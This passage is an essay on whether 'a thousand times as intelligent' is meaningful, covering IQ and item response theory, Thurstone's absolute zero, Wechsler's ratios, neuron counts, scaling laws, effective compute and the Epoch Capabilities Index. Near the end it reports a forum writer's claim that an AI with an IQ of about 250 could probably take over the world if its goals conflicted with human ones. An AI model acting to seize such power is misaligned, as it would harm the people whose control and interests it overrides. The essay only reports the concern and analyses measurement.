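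The standard deviation is not a stable unit, because it depends on the group being tested. In the 1920s, educational testers often used another measure of spread, the quartile deviation, which is half the distance between the scores that cut off the bottom and top quarters. Thurstone objected at the time, in *The Unit of Measurement in Education Scales*, that it changes from one age group to another and that a unit has to be constant. Comparisons with machines have the same problem. If better schooling raised the lowest scores in a country, the standard deviation would shrink, and an unchanged machine would be more standard deviations ahead of people.

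### Item response theory

Item response theory gives test makers a better unit. It treats each answer as a contest between a person and a question. In its simplest version, known as the Rasch model, a person of ability θ answers a question of difficulty *b* correctly with probability

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - b)}}$$

If ability equals difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. The logarithm of the odds of a correct answer is ability (θ) minus difficulty (*b*). This is the Bradley-Terry model used for chess, with the question as the opponent. Each additional unit of ability, called a logit, multiplies the odds by *e*, or about 2.72.

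On this scale, a thousandfold gain is 6.9 logits, which multiplies a person's odds of answering each question correctly by 1,000. The equivalent in IQ points depends on the test. It is 104 points if people's abilities have a standard deviation of one logit, and 52 points if the standard deviation is two logits. A gap of 52 points is about the distance between an average person and someone in the top one in 4,000.

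Ability in logits, like an Elo rating, is at best on an interval scale with an arbitrary zero. Ratios of odds are still meaningful, but a single ratio can describe a gain in ability only if the gain helps equally on every question. Many tests use a version of the model that gives each question its own multiplier for θ − *b*, which reflects how sharply the question separates more able people from less able ones. A gain that multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 1,000 on a question with a multiplier of 1 multiplies them by about 32 on a question with a multiplier of one half, and by a million on one with a multiplier of 2.

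### Thurstone's absolute zero

Thurstone believed he could find a true zero. He began with *A Method of Scaling Psychological and Educational Tests* (1925), which used the psychologist Cyril Burt's results from 3,000 London schoolchildren. He assumed little more than that ability at each age is normally distributed. If half of all seven-year-olds answer a question correctly, its difficulty is at the seven-year-old average. If 84% do, its difficulty is one standard deviation below that average. Eight-year-olds answer many of the same questions, and comparing the questions' difficulties for the two ages shows how much higher the eight-year-olds' average is and how much wider their spread is. Repeating this for each pair of ages puts all the children on one scale.

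The scale still lacked a zero, which Thurstone derived in 1928. As children grow older, both their average score and the standard deviation rise. He extended this trend backwards to the point where the standard deviation would be zero, and took that point as the scale's zero. Suppose, with invented numbers, that seven-year-olds average 40 with a standard deviation of 10, and fourteen-year-olds average 70 with a standard deviation of 16. The standard deviation rises by 6 as the average rises by 30, so the standard deviation would reach zero at an average of −10. Measured from there, the two averages are 50 and 80, and fourteen-year-olds are 1.6 times as able as seven-year-olds. In *The Absolute Zero in Intelligence Measurement*, Thurstone claimed that the method gave the first true curve of mental growth, and even the age at which test intelligence begins.

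The last step is the weak one. If all very young infants had the same ability, the standard deviation of their ability would be zero, whatever that ability was. Similarly, new coins from a mint all weigh nearly the same, but this doesn't mean that their weight is near zero.

The trend is also less regular than the method requires. Bayley (1949), in *Consistency and Variability in the Growth of Intelligence*, reported on Berkeley children tested up to 38 times between birth and eighteen. The standard deviation of their IQs was almost 20 points at one month, under 7 at one year and about 24 at ten years. Other infant tests also showed the smallest spread at around one year. Bayley used mental ages and raw scores rather than Thurstone's units, and had at most 61 children, so her results do not refute him. But a line through data like hers could reach zero in very different places, depending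 on which ages it started from. She also doubted that anyone could ever devise one test in absolute units for all ages, because a baby's abilities are so different from those of a child who can talk.

A misplaced zero can matter outside psychology. In the 1960s the American educational researcher Benjamin Bloom concluded that children have half of their adult intelligence by the age of four and 80% by eight. According to Hopf (1971), in *Entwicklung der Intelligenz und Reform des Bildungswesens*, this became a central argument for reforming preschool education. Bloom got the 50% by squaring the correlation of 0.71 between children's IQs at four and at seventeen. A different test of the same children at eighteen gave a correlation of 0.52, which squares to 27%. When Bloom tried to construct an absolute scale, the halfway point moved from four years to about eight and a half. Hopf holds that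 a zero of intelligence is inconceivable, and compares intelligence tests to measuring height from the knee or the hip instead of the floor.

### Wechsler's ratios and Jensen's reaction times

David Wechsler, the American psychologist whose name is on some of the most widely used IQ tests, asked how many times better the most able people are than the least able. In *The Range of Human Capacities*, Wechsler (1935) collected published measurements ranging from height to card sorting. For each set, he imagined a thousand people in order, dropped the first and last, and divided the 999th person's value by the 2nd person's. Stephenson's (1936) review of the book lists some of the roughly ninety results.

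| Measurement | Highest value divided by lowest |
|---|---|
| Body temperature | 1.04 |
| Height | 1.28 |
| Pulse rate | 1.86 |
| IQ | 2.30 |
| Body weight | 2.44 |
| Card sorting | 2.50 |
| A hard learning task | 3.81 |

Wechsler concluded that people differ much less than we usually think. If he is right, a thousandfold difference is far larger than any difference between people. If the top of the human range is 2.5 times the bottom, reaching a factor of a thousand would mean multiplying by 2.5 about seven and a half times.

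Stephenson, a British psychologist, admired the book but did not accept that its result held for the mind. He described an intelligence test that about 400 students took each year for entrance to University College London. The second-lowest and second-highest scores were about 50 and 400, a ratio of 8. He thought the ratio could reach the hundreds with a wider range of people. The ratio depends, he said, on what one takes to be the "units of amount".

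Some of Wechsler's ratios are also ratios of quantities without a true zero. His 2.30 for IQ would change if the average were set at 500 instead of 100. His 1.04 for body temperature must have been calculated in Celsius or Fahrenheit, because in kelvin that ratio would put healthy people about twelve degrees apart. His ratios for weight and card sorting avoid this problem because kilograms and seconds have a true zero. In Genetics and Human Agency's *David Wechsler on cognitive capacity*, the psychologist Eric Turkheimer objects that Wechsler took "capacity" to mean volume, as in the capacity of the skull or the lungs, and extended the word to intelligence. Volume has a true zero, so the comparison makes it easy to assume that intelligence has one too.

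Arthur Jensen, an American psychologist best known for his disputed claims about the inheritance of intelligence, hoped to get a ratio scale by measuring reaction times. A reaction time of 300 milliseconds is half of 600 in any country and any decade. In a typical experiment, a person rests a finger on a button, waits for one of several lights to come on, and then moves the finger to the button beside that light as fast as possible. Reaction times get longer as the number of lights increases, and people with shorter and more consistent times tend to have somewhat higher IQs.

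The objection is that a true zero for time does not give intelligence a true zero. The length of the mercury column in a thermometer has a true zero, but doubling that length does not double the temperature. People take roughly a fifth of a second to press a button when a light comes on. A simple electronic circuit can respond more than a thousand times faster, but nobody would call it a thousand times as intelligent. Memory tests that count how many digits a person can repeat have the same problem. Most adults manage about seven, and a cheap phone can store a thousand times that many without understanding any of them.

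### Is intelligence a quantity at all?

Thurstone, Wechsler and Jensen all assumed that there is an amount of intelligence to measure, but the Australian psychologist Joel Michell doubts this. A quantity such as length has more structure than a ranking. Two one-metre rods laid end to end match a two-metre rod, and this additive structure gives "twice as long" its meaning. Michell argues that whether a mental attribute has such a structure is an empirical question, and that psychologists have mostly assumed the answer. We can rank pianists without there being any amount of piano-playing that separates them. If intelligence is like this, there are no units to count from zero, so the missing zero is a minor problem.

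Physicists made similar complaints decades earlier. The physicist Norman Campbell set out strict conditions for measurement, and *Norman Campbell's Theory of Fundamental Measurement* credits Stevens with the most vigorous reply to these complaints. Under Stevens's scheme of four scales, any consistent rule for assigning numbers counts as measurement of some kind. This lets psychologists call an IQ test a measurement, but it does not turn an ordinal scale into a ratio scale.

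Michell has also pointed out that the Rasch model's unit, the logit, exists only because people answer inconsistently. If they always correctly answered questions easier than their ability and always missed harder ones, the test would be free of error, but it would show only the order of people and questions, not the distances between them. This is a paradox because we usually expect a unit to get clearer as measurement improves.

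Intelligence may still come in amounts, despite Michell's doubts. Temperature, too, was little more than an order of hotter and colder until physicists developed thermometers and a theory of heat. In 1964 the mathematical psychologist Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey showed how to test for additive structure without laying anything end to end, by checking whether two factors, such as a person's ability and a question's difficulty, combine consistently. If intelligence passed such a test, the sizes of differences in intelligence would be meaningful, but the scale would still have no zero.

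### Scores that nobody has

Some writers use IQ for minds beyond any that have existed. The physicist Stephen Hsu calculates that genetic engineering, taken to its limit, could produce people a hundred standard deviations above the average, which Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* gives as an IQ of 1,000 or so. (At 15 points each, a hundred standard deviations would be 1,600.)

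A coin-tossing model shows where such numbers can come from. In this model, at each of 10,000 places in the genome, a person has an even chance of getting a variant that slightly raises intelligence or one that slightly lowers it. The number of favourable variants is then like the number of heads in 10,000 coin tosses, which averages 5,000 with a standard deviation of 50. A person with all 10,000 would be astronomically rare, at a hundred standard deviations above the average, but would have only twice the average number of favourable variants. Neither figure determines how well that person would think.

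The usual reply to Hsu is that an IQ of 1,000 describes only how rare a person would be, and no population is large enough to include such a person. On a normal curve, that score is 60 standard deviations above the average, and fewer than one person in 10^780 would reach it. Even an IQ of 200 corresponds to about one person in 77 billion, nearly ten times the number of people alive. Test makers have far less data: a sample of 3,000 people will on average include one person above about 151, so higher scores depend increasingly on the assumed shape of the curve. This is partly why the ratio IQ is still used. Silverman, who works with gifted children, recommends ratio methods for identifying the most exceptional of them.

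The reply is right about IQ, but it does not show that people or machines can't go far beyond the human range. Plant breeders have produced maize with much more protein than any plant in the original field. They can describe it in standard deviations of the original population, even though no plant in that population was so far out, because they can weigh the protein in grams. Harder questions could distinguish a machine from the best human, and item response theory could place both on one scale if enough questions linked them. But the result would depend on the chosen questions and would be in logits. Converting it to IQ would only express the distance in human standard deviations, and there would still be no unit of intelligence comparable to grams of protein.

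### How wide is the human range?

A unit could also come from the distance in intelligence between people. Eliezer Yudkowsky has long argued that this distance is tiny. Because human brains are so alike, he places the village idiot and Einstein at almost the same point, far above the chimpanzee. People naturally picture a much larger gap, with Einstein as far above an average person as a chimpanzee is above a mouse. If Yudkowsky is right, an AI that took decades to reach the level of an ordinary person might pass Einstein almost at once.

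Scott Alexander, who wrote Slate Star Codex, had found this convincing until he looked at evidence that the researcher Katja Grace had collected. Chess programs needed about fifty years to go from beating the worst human players to beating the best. Go programs also improved gradually before AlphaGo's sudden jump in 2016. Alexander asks why machines took so long to cross the human range if it were tiny.

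Grace's own explanation is that harmful mutations keep damaging a complicated design. Machines of the same model can work very differently when random parts are broken, but this shows little about how hard the model was to design or would be to improve. Alexander replied that the gap between a mouse and an average person still looks immeasurably larger than the gap between an average person and Einstein. He also considered whether chess is a poor test because brains did not evolve for it. A child whose powerful computer is locked to run only *Minecraft* could build a calculator from the game's blocks, but it would be very slow. People may differ in chess mainly because some get around a similar restriction better than others.

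Alexander's boldest suggestion is that the range of human intelligence is immense. On an imaginary "Zoological IQ", a mouse might score 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. Everyone in the human range would be far ahead of the chimpanzee, but most of the scale would lie between people. Alexander looks for support in the encephalization quotient, which compares an animal's brain size with its body size. It is 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimpanzees and 7.5 for humans. The gap between mouse and chimpanzee is larger than the gap between chimpanzee and human by ratio (five times against three), but smaller by subtraction (2 against 5). Alexander says he does not know which comparison to use.

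The chess evidence has the same weakness. Fifty years measures how quickly programmers and computer makers improved their products, so a different pace of work would have produced a different width for the human range. But the evidence still counts against the claim that machines must cross that range in a day, at least for a skill like chess.

Wechsler's small ratios for single abilities and the large differences in chess can both be right. According to Stephenson, Wechsler thought that a genius has only slightly more capacity than a superior person, but that this leads to vast differences in output. If output in some kind of work is proportional to the product of seven abilities, a person who is 2.5 times as good at each will produce about 600 times as much.

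A forecaster who counts in human ranges has to choose between Yudkowsky's picture and Alexander's imaginary scale. If Yudkowsky's picture is right, a machine one human range above Einstein would be hard to tell from Einstein. On Alexander's scale, that machine would score 350 and be further above Einstein than the average person is above a mouse.

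## Does a thousand times more brain or computing power make a thousand times more intelligence?

Test scores can't show that one system is a thousand times as intelligent as another. Forecasters often turn to brains and computing power instead, because nerve cells and arithmetic operations can be counted, and one count can be a thousand times another. But these counts measure intelligence only if intelligence varies with them in a known way.

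### Neurons in mice, people and elephants

A mouse has about 71 million neurons (nerve cells) in its brain, and a human has about 86 billion, roughly 1,200 times as many. The comparison suggests that another factor of a thousand could put a machine as far beyond us as we are beyond mice. But it does not show that people are 1,200 times as intelligent as mice, because two brains are too few to establish how intelligence grows with the number of neurons. Intelligence might be proportional to that number, to its square or to its logarithm.

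The human neuron count is uncertain, though this is a small problem compared with the elephant. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, argues that the true average could be between 61 and 99 billion, which would make the ratio to the mouse between about 860 and 1,400.

*The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reports that one adult male African elephant had 257 billion neurons, three times the human number. If intelligence were proportional to the number of neurons, the elephant would be three times as intelligent as a person. But 97.5% of its neurons are in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps control movement. Its cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer that people use for planning and language, has 5.6 billion neurons, about a third of the 16.3 billion in a human cortex.

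Herculano-Houzel and colleagues conclude that our superior abilities are associated with the number of neurons in the cortex, not in the whole brain. They may be right, and they suggest that the elephant's extra cerebellar neurons process signals from its trunk and from very low sounds. But the same research group had earlier proposed counting the cortex and cerebellum together, and by that measure the elephant ranks far above us. Choosing between the two counts depends on already knowing that people are more intelligent than elephants, so the chosen count can't be used to measure how much more intelligent people are.

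Neurons also differ in size and structure. Including their branches, an elephant's cortical neurons are on average 10 to 40 times as large as those of other mammals. *Of mice and men*, which compared brain tissue from the two species, found that human neurons have many more branches than mouse neurons. Even within one species, the number of neurons is a poor guide to intelligence. *The uniqueness of the human brain* reviews three studies in which the number of cortical neurons varied among people by 100% or more, and nobody takes this to mean that some healthy adults are twice as intelligent as others. Brain size is no substitute for a neuron count, because *When larger brains do not have more neurons*, a study of 19 mice of the same age, found that the mice with larger brains did not have more neurons.

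### Computation as a local unit

The computer scientist Boaz Barak makes a more modest claim for such counts by comparing intelligence with wealth. Dollars measure wealth fairly well within one country at one time, but poorly across countries or centuries. Barak holds that neurons are likewise a "local" unit of intelligence for closely related species, and that computation is the local unit for AI models that share a basic design and a good training method. Computation is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Among models of this kind, those trained with more FLOP are more intelligent.

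Barak calls his unit "local", which limits it a great deal. He does not try to put people, elephants and GPT-4 on one scale, and he doubts that anyone could. His unit therefore cannot support the claim that a machine is a thousand times as intelligent as a person. It also stops working when developers change the design or the training method. Even where it works, his argument supports only a ranking. He gives no reason to think that a model with twice the FLOP has twice the intelligence, in the way that a person with twice the dollars has twice the wealth.

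The claim is only approximate, even for the cases it was meant to cover. One reader objected that Neanderthals had brains about as large as ours, and that Einstein's was smaller than average. Barak himself noted that small, well-tuned chatbots could compete fairly well with models that had about a hundred times their training computation. He answered that tuning makes a model more useful rather than more intelligent, since more than 99.9% of the computation went into pretraining, the first phase, in which the model learns to predict text. This protects the claim from the evidence, but forecasts are mostly about what machines will do, so usefulness matters to them. Training methods have also changed since then. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, an experiment published in September 2026, attributes many of the last two years' gains to reinforcement learning, a later phase in which a model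 attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever worked.

### What a thousand times the compute does to prediction

Researchers have measured how performance changes with the amount of computation, or "compute", used in pretraining. They train many models of different sizes and fit a formula, called a scaling law, to the results. They measure performance by the loss, which is higher the worse a model predicts text. At each point in a passage, the model gives a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. The loss is the average, over the passage, of minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that predicted every token correctly and with certainty would have a loss of zero.

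Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that if developers divide their compute well between a larger model and more training text, the loss is

$$L = \left(\frac{C_c}{C}\right)^{0.050}$$

where *C* is the compute and *C_c* is a constant. A thousand times the compute multiplies the loss by 1,000 to the power −0.05, which is 0.71, so the loss falls by 29%. Halving the loss takes about a million times the compute. Cutting it to a thousandth would take 10^60 times.

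How large a 29% fall in loss seems depends on how it is expressed. At a loss of 3.0, the model typically gives the right token a probability of 5%. A 29% fall brings the loss to 2.12 and raises the typical probability to 12%, which is 2.4 times as high. From a starting loss of 2.0, the same percentage fall raises the probability from 14% to 24%, which is 1.8 times as high. The loss is also an average over all tokens, so it doesn't show which predictions improved. Most tokens are easy to predict, so a model may gain a valuable ability, such as arithmetic, while its loss hardly changes.

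Later work revised the law. Kaplan and colleagues had noted that the trend must flatten before it reaches zero, and *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), usually called the Chinchilla paper after the model it describes, built this into the formula:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

*N* is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and *D* is the number of tokens in the training text. *E* is a floor that no amount of compute can lower, because nobody can be certain what a writer will write next. The paper also changed the advice on how to divide compute between model size and training text. Under the 2020 law, a developer with a thousand times the compute should train a model about 155 times as large on six or seven times as much text. Under the revised law, both should be about 32 times as large.

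*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed the data from a published graph and found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early. The correction raises the estimated floor on the loss from 1.69 to 1.82. With the corrected numbers, a thousand times the compute removes 71% of the loss above the floor, up from 66%.

The 71% is much larger than the 29% mostly because it is measured from a different zero point. By the corrected formula, a well-planned increase from 10^21 to 10^24 FLOP lowers the total loss from 2.31 to 1.96, a drop of 15%. The part above the floor falls from 0.49 to 0.14, which is the 71%. The 15% treats perfect prediction as zero, while the 71% treats the best possible prediction as zero, and both are reasonable. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveyed the published exponents and found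 that nearly all studies get about 0.05 when they fit a law without a floor. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) likewise found that the two laws roughly agree after adjusting for the form of the equation, the size of the models and the way each team counted parameters.

The exponent can also differ from one range of experiments to another, which is why *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes a scaling law as a local empirical model.

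### Effective compute

Developers also find better algorithms and training data. Researchers count these gains together with the growth in hardware by using effective compute, which Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines as training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency. If a new method reaches the old performance with a third of the compute, a run of 10^25 FLOP using the new method counts as 3 × 10^25 FLOP of effective compute, which is how much the old method would have needed to match it.

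Estimating the efficiency gain requires some measure of performance. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used the capability score behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They assumed that a model's score is

$$\text{score} = k \ln F + b$$

where *F* is training compute, *k* is how much the score gains from compute and *b* is the quality of the algorithms. Three families of Llama models, each trained by one recipe at several sizes, gave an average *k* of 0.168. The best models' *b* rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 and taking the exponential gives a factor of about 6, so each year developers needed only a sixth of the compute to reach the same score.

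By the same numbers, a thousandfold increase in compute with algorithms held fixed adds 0.168 × ln 1,000, or about 1.16 points, to the score. That is slightly more than the 1.05-point gap between GPT-4, which scores 1.60, and GPT-5, which scores 2.65.

At close to recent rates, effective compute would grow a thousandfold in about two and a half years. This assumes that training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms improve threefold, which together make effective compute grow 15-fold a year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites a slightly lower growth rate for training compute, 4.1-fold a year for notable models. The threefold figure for algorithms comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which covered 2012 to 2023. The highest well-known estimate of algorithmic progress is 60-fold a year, from *Catch-Up Algorithmic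 Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (December 2025), by the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

| Source of the algorithmic rate | Algorithmic gain per year | Gain in effective compute per year | Time to a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No algorithmic progress | 1 | 5 | 4.3 years |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3 | 15 | 2.6 years |
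| Ho and colleagues | 6 | 30 | 2.0 years |
| MIRI | 60 | 300 | 1.2 years |

The last row is not directly comparable to the others, because MIRI measured how fast followers catch up. For each level of performance on an index of benchmarks, it measured how fast the smallest amount of compute that reaches that level has fallen. Followers can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, which is called distillation. Whoever builds the most capable model first can't use this shortcut, so the rate for catching up may be much higher than the rate at the frontier.

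The estimate of 60 is also uncertain. The yearly gains ranged from 2 to about 30,000 at different performance levels. Their weighted average was 57, rounded to 60 in the title, and their median was 16. A critic suspected that the result depended heavily on two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. When the author left them out, the average fell to 44 and the median stayed the same. MIRI expects about 20 for the coming year, with an 80% chance that the rate is between 2 and 200.

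The other estimates have wide ranges too. Ho and colleagues' central figure of 6 could be anywhere from 1 to 50, mostly because the three Llama families disagree about *k*. Epoch AI's newsletter gives a personal best guess of 10 for all phases of training, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. If compute keeps growing fivefold a year, a thousandfold gain would take between about fifteen months and three years over that interval.

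### A unit that stretches

Multiplying compute by an efficiency gain makes sense only if a better algorithm reduces the compute needed by the same factor in small training runs as in large ones. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by taking a small transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, and replacing its modern parts with older ones. Most parts had improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. The gains also overlapped, so multiplying them overstated the combined gain nearly threefold.

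Then they compared the transformer with the LSTM, the kind of network it replaced. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. The transformer's advantage grows with the size of the training run, and extending the trend to the compute used in 2023 gives an advantage of 352 times. The other change whose benefit grows with scale is the Chinchilla paper's advice on how to divide compute between model and text, which adds another factor of 3.7 at that size. With the smaller improvements included, the total gain is a factor of 3,360. For a run of 10^16 FLOP, about a million times smaller, the same decade of algorithmic progress could give a gain of only a factor of 20.

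The size of the unit therefore depends on where one measures it and which older method one uses for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever larger transformers that all use mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network works on each token. The algorithmic gain of these models over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, while their gain over ordinary transformers stays at a factor of two. If compute grows 4.1-fold a year, the same series takes 3.6 years to gain a factor of a thousand in LSTM-equivalent compute but 4.9 years in transformer-equivalent compute.

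The experiments were small, and the largest transformer had 29 million parameters. Epoch AI points out that the 2023 figures come from extrapolating the trend across about five orders of magnitude. A slightly different trend for LSTMs would change the totals considerably. There is also some evidence against scale-dependence. *Algorithmic progress in language models* found only negligible changes in the scaling exponents in its historical data, though Ho and colleagues say they had too little data to test for scale-dependence in detail.

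*Pretraining progress is mostly data* measured efficiency gains independently at small scale, by training combinations of the model designs and text collections publicly available in each year from 2019 to 2025, with up to 10^19 FLOP. Better text made training 12 times more efficient and better models made it 3.7 times more efficient. Together they improved efficiency by a factor of 1.57 a year. With efficiency improving at that rate, a thousandfold gain in effective compute would take 3.4 years. We would expect this if many algorithmic gains appear only in larger runs. But carefully filtered text may help small models more than large ones, so for data the unit may shrink with scale instead of growing.

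*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) concludes that the usual model, in which capability is algorithms times compute, is misspecified. It considers an extreme alternative in which better algorithms help only while there is enough training compute to use them. Under that alternative, a thousandfold improvement in algorithms alone might do very little. This matters for forecasts in which AI systems speed up research without getting more hardware.

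### Intelligence as the logarithm of effective compute

In 2026 a writer on the forum LessWrong proposed an exchange rate between effective compute and IQ. On a typical AI benchmark, the success rate follows an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of effective compute, and rises from 10% to 90% with about a tenfold increase in effective compute. In item response theory, the chance of answering a single question correctly follows the same curve, and rises from 10% to 90% over about 50 IQ points. Matching the two curves makes each tenfold increase worth about 50 IQ points. The writer gives a plausible range of 25 to 100. A thousandfold increase would then be worth about 150 points, with a range of 75 to 300.

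If this is right, exponential growth in effective compute produces only steady growth in IQ. Getting from 100 to 1,000 would take 18 orders of magnitude more effective compute. The author thinks this is far more than better chips, better algorithms and a larger power supply could provide in the near future. But even a 150-point gain worries the author. A mind with a 100-point lead could choose contests it would almost always win, and the author thinks an AI with an IQ of 250 could probably take over the world if its goals conflicted with ours.

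One commenter objected that the shape of the benchmark curves comes from how benchmarks are designed. Nobody publishes a test that current models have already mastered, designers adjust the difficulty so that the test lasts a while, and any test with a top score must show diminishing returns near the top. The curves might therefore look the same however fast AI was improving. The author replied that the logarithmic scale gives the simplest description because it makes the curves symmetrical and similar in width.

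This reply doesn't answer the objection. The author inferred that the curves are one order of magnitude of effective compute wide, rather than measuring it, from the observation that a benchmark lasts about a year and the assumption that effective compute grows tenfold a year. If designers aim for tests that last about a year, the conversion from compute to IQ points depends on their habits. It also depends on the assumed growth rate. If effective compute grows 15-fold, 30-fold or 300-fold a year, as in the table above, a thousandfold gain is worth about 130, 100 or 60 IQ points instead of 150.

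The comparison also sets a model's progress on a whole benchmark against a figure of 50 IQ points that applies to a single question. A benchmark contains easy and hard questions, so a model goes from 10% to 90% on the whole test more slowly than it would on any single question. Correcting for this would raise the number of IQ points per order of magnitude.

More direct evidence gives a lower estimate. The website TrackingAI gives AI models an IQ-style test that it keeps offline, so they are less likely to have seen the answers in training. The best scores rose from about 90 in early 2024 to about 125 in the first half of 2026, or 15 to 20 points a year. With tenfold growth a year, a thousandfold gain takes three years and would add 45 to 60 points, which is below the author's whole range. The author treats these scores as a lower bound, because AI models are very uneven and their weakest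 skills lower the total. That is plausible, but if models are so unlike people that their IQ scores mislead, it is also hard to interpret an estimate of how many IQ points a thousandfold gain would add.

By the author's rate, a model trained in the standard way with half the parameters of another should be about 30 IQ points behind. Another commenter saw no such gap between GLM-5.3 and its smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash. The author answered that companies distil their small models from larger ones, so the usual relation between size and training doesn't hold for them. This is probably true, but it rules out one of the few ways to test the claim.

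The exchange rate fits human brains badly. A person three standard deviations above the average is 90 IQ points ahead of a person three below. At 50 points per order of magnitude, that gap corresponds to about 60 times as much effective compute, but human brains do not differ nearly that much in size or energy use. One proposed explanation is that people differ in how efficiently their brains learn, or in how many neurons they use for abstract thought. Either way, IQ would not depend on the total amount of hardware, and the rate would be local in Barak's sense.

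Even if every number in the argument is right, intelligence grows as the logarithm of effective compute only because IQ points, like Elo points in chess, are already logarithmic. If ten times the effective compute raises a system's success rate from 10% to 90%, its odds of success rise from 1/9 to 9, a factor of 81. A thousand times the effective compute then multiplies the odds by 81 × 81 × 81, which makes the system about 530,000 times as strong if strength is measured by odds. If the rise from 10% to 90% takes a hundred times the effective compute, which is the slow end of the author's range for benchmarks, a thousand times the effective compute multiplies the odds by 729.

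## What does a factor of a thousand mean on the scales used for today's AI systems?

Most published claims about AI progress are based on tests of what the systems can do, and few on IQ or computing power. Developers report the percentage of a benchmark's problems that a model solves. Epoch AI combines many such percentages into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reports how long the tasks a model can complete would take a person. From GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model of September 2026, the ECI rose by a third, while METR's measure rose several hundredfold.

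### Percentage scores

FrontierMath Tier 4 is Epoch AI's set of research-level mathematics problems. When it launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

| Measure | July 2025 | September 2026 | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of problems solved | 5% | 97.6% | about 20 |
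| Share of problems missed | 95% | 2.4% | about 40 |
| Odds of solving a problem | 1 to 19 | about 41 to 1 | about 770 |

The factor for odds is the product of the other two.

If a system starts by solving 5% of the problems on a test, the share it solves can't rise by more than a factor of 20. The share it misses could fall by a factor of a thousand, to about one problem in 1,050, but a test would need more than a thousand problems to show it. Multiplying the system's odds of solving a problem by a thousand would raise its score to 98.1%, only half a point above Astra's.

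On a small test, the odds depend heavily on one or two problems. Epoch AI had corrected the set before Astra took it, which left 43 of the original 50 problems. A system that misses two of the 43 has odds of 20.5 to 1, and a system that misses one has odds of 42 to 1. These are about 390 and 800 times the odds for the 5% score of July 2025. A system that misses none has infinite odds, but a perfect score shows only that no problem on the test was too hard for the system.

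Which of these factors matters depends on the use. Lewis, who argued that AI capability has no natural scale, contrasts an autopilot with a system that makes scientific breakthroughs. An autopilot that gives the correct control inputs 97.6% of the time is still useless, and nearly all of its value comes from eliminating the last errors. For breakthroughs, any success rate above zero could be transformative, and a higher rate is a bonus. Similarly, a mathematician who can easily check a proof cares mostly about the twentyfold gain in problems solved.

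The odds come closest to the strengths used in chess, but they mean less here. Being good at chess is almost the same thing as winning games, but a model could solve the problems on one list without being good at mathematics in general. Lewis similarly points out that a model that beats another at coding contests with odds of 1,000 to 1 isn't necessarily a thousand times better at coding.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

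A single benchmark is useful only until models master it, often within months. Ho and colleagues devised the method behind the ECI to link old and new benchmarks on one scale. They assumed that a model's score on a benchmark is

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha (C - D)}}$$

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. This is item response theory with whole benchmarks in place of single questions.

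Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. No model had to take every test. If GPT-2 and GPT-4 share one benchmark, and GPT-4 and GPT-5 share another, the fit can place all three on the same scale. The capability of the best models rose in nearly a straight line, by about 0.55 units a year, even though the fit used no release dates.

The predicted scores depend on *C* and *D* only through their difference. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty therefore changes no prediction, and neither does doubling them all and halving every α. To get definite numbers, Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of everyday reasoning about ambiguous sentences, to 0 and its α to 1. If they had instead set the difficulty of one of the hardest benchmarks of 2025 to 0, every model on their list would have had a negative capability.

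GPT-4 scores 125.8 on the published index, GPT-5 scores 150 and GPT-6 Astra scores 167, so one could say that Astra is 1.33 times as capable as GPT-4. On the original scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 1.05 units higher. If the published index only stretches and shifts that scale, each original unit equals about 23 index points. Astra would then score about 3.4 on the original scale, which is 2.1 times GPT-4's score.

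A thousandfold gain has no fixed meaning on such a scale. If models improve by 0.55 units a year on the original scale, they would take about 4,800 years to reach a thousand times GPT-5's score. At the same rate of improvement, they would take about 11,800 years to do so on the published index.

The size of one difference in points relative to another is the same on either scale. Ho and colleagues suggest using the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 as a yardstick, and by that measure Astra is 1.7 steps above GPT-4 on both scales. Differences in points can also be used to predict benchmark results. The gap between GPT-4 and Astra, about 1.8 original units, multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 6 on a benchmark with an α of 1, such as WinoGrande, and by more than 200 on a benchmark with an α of 3. Multiplying the odds by a thousand would take a gain of 159 index points for the first benchmark but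 only 53 for the second.

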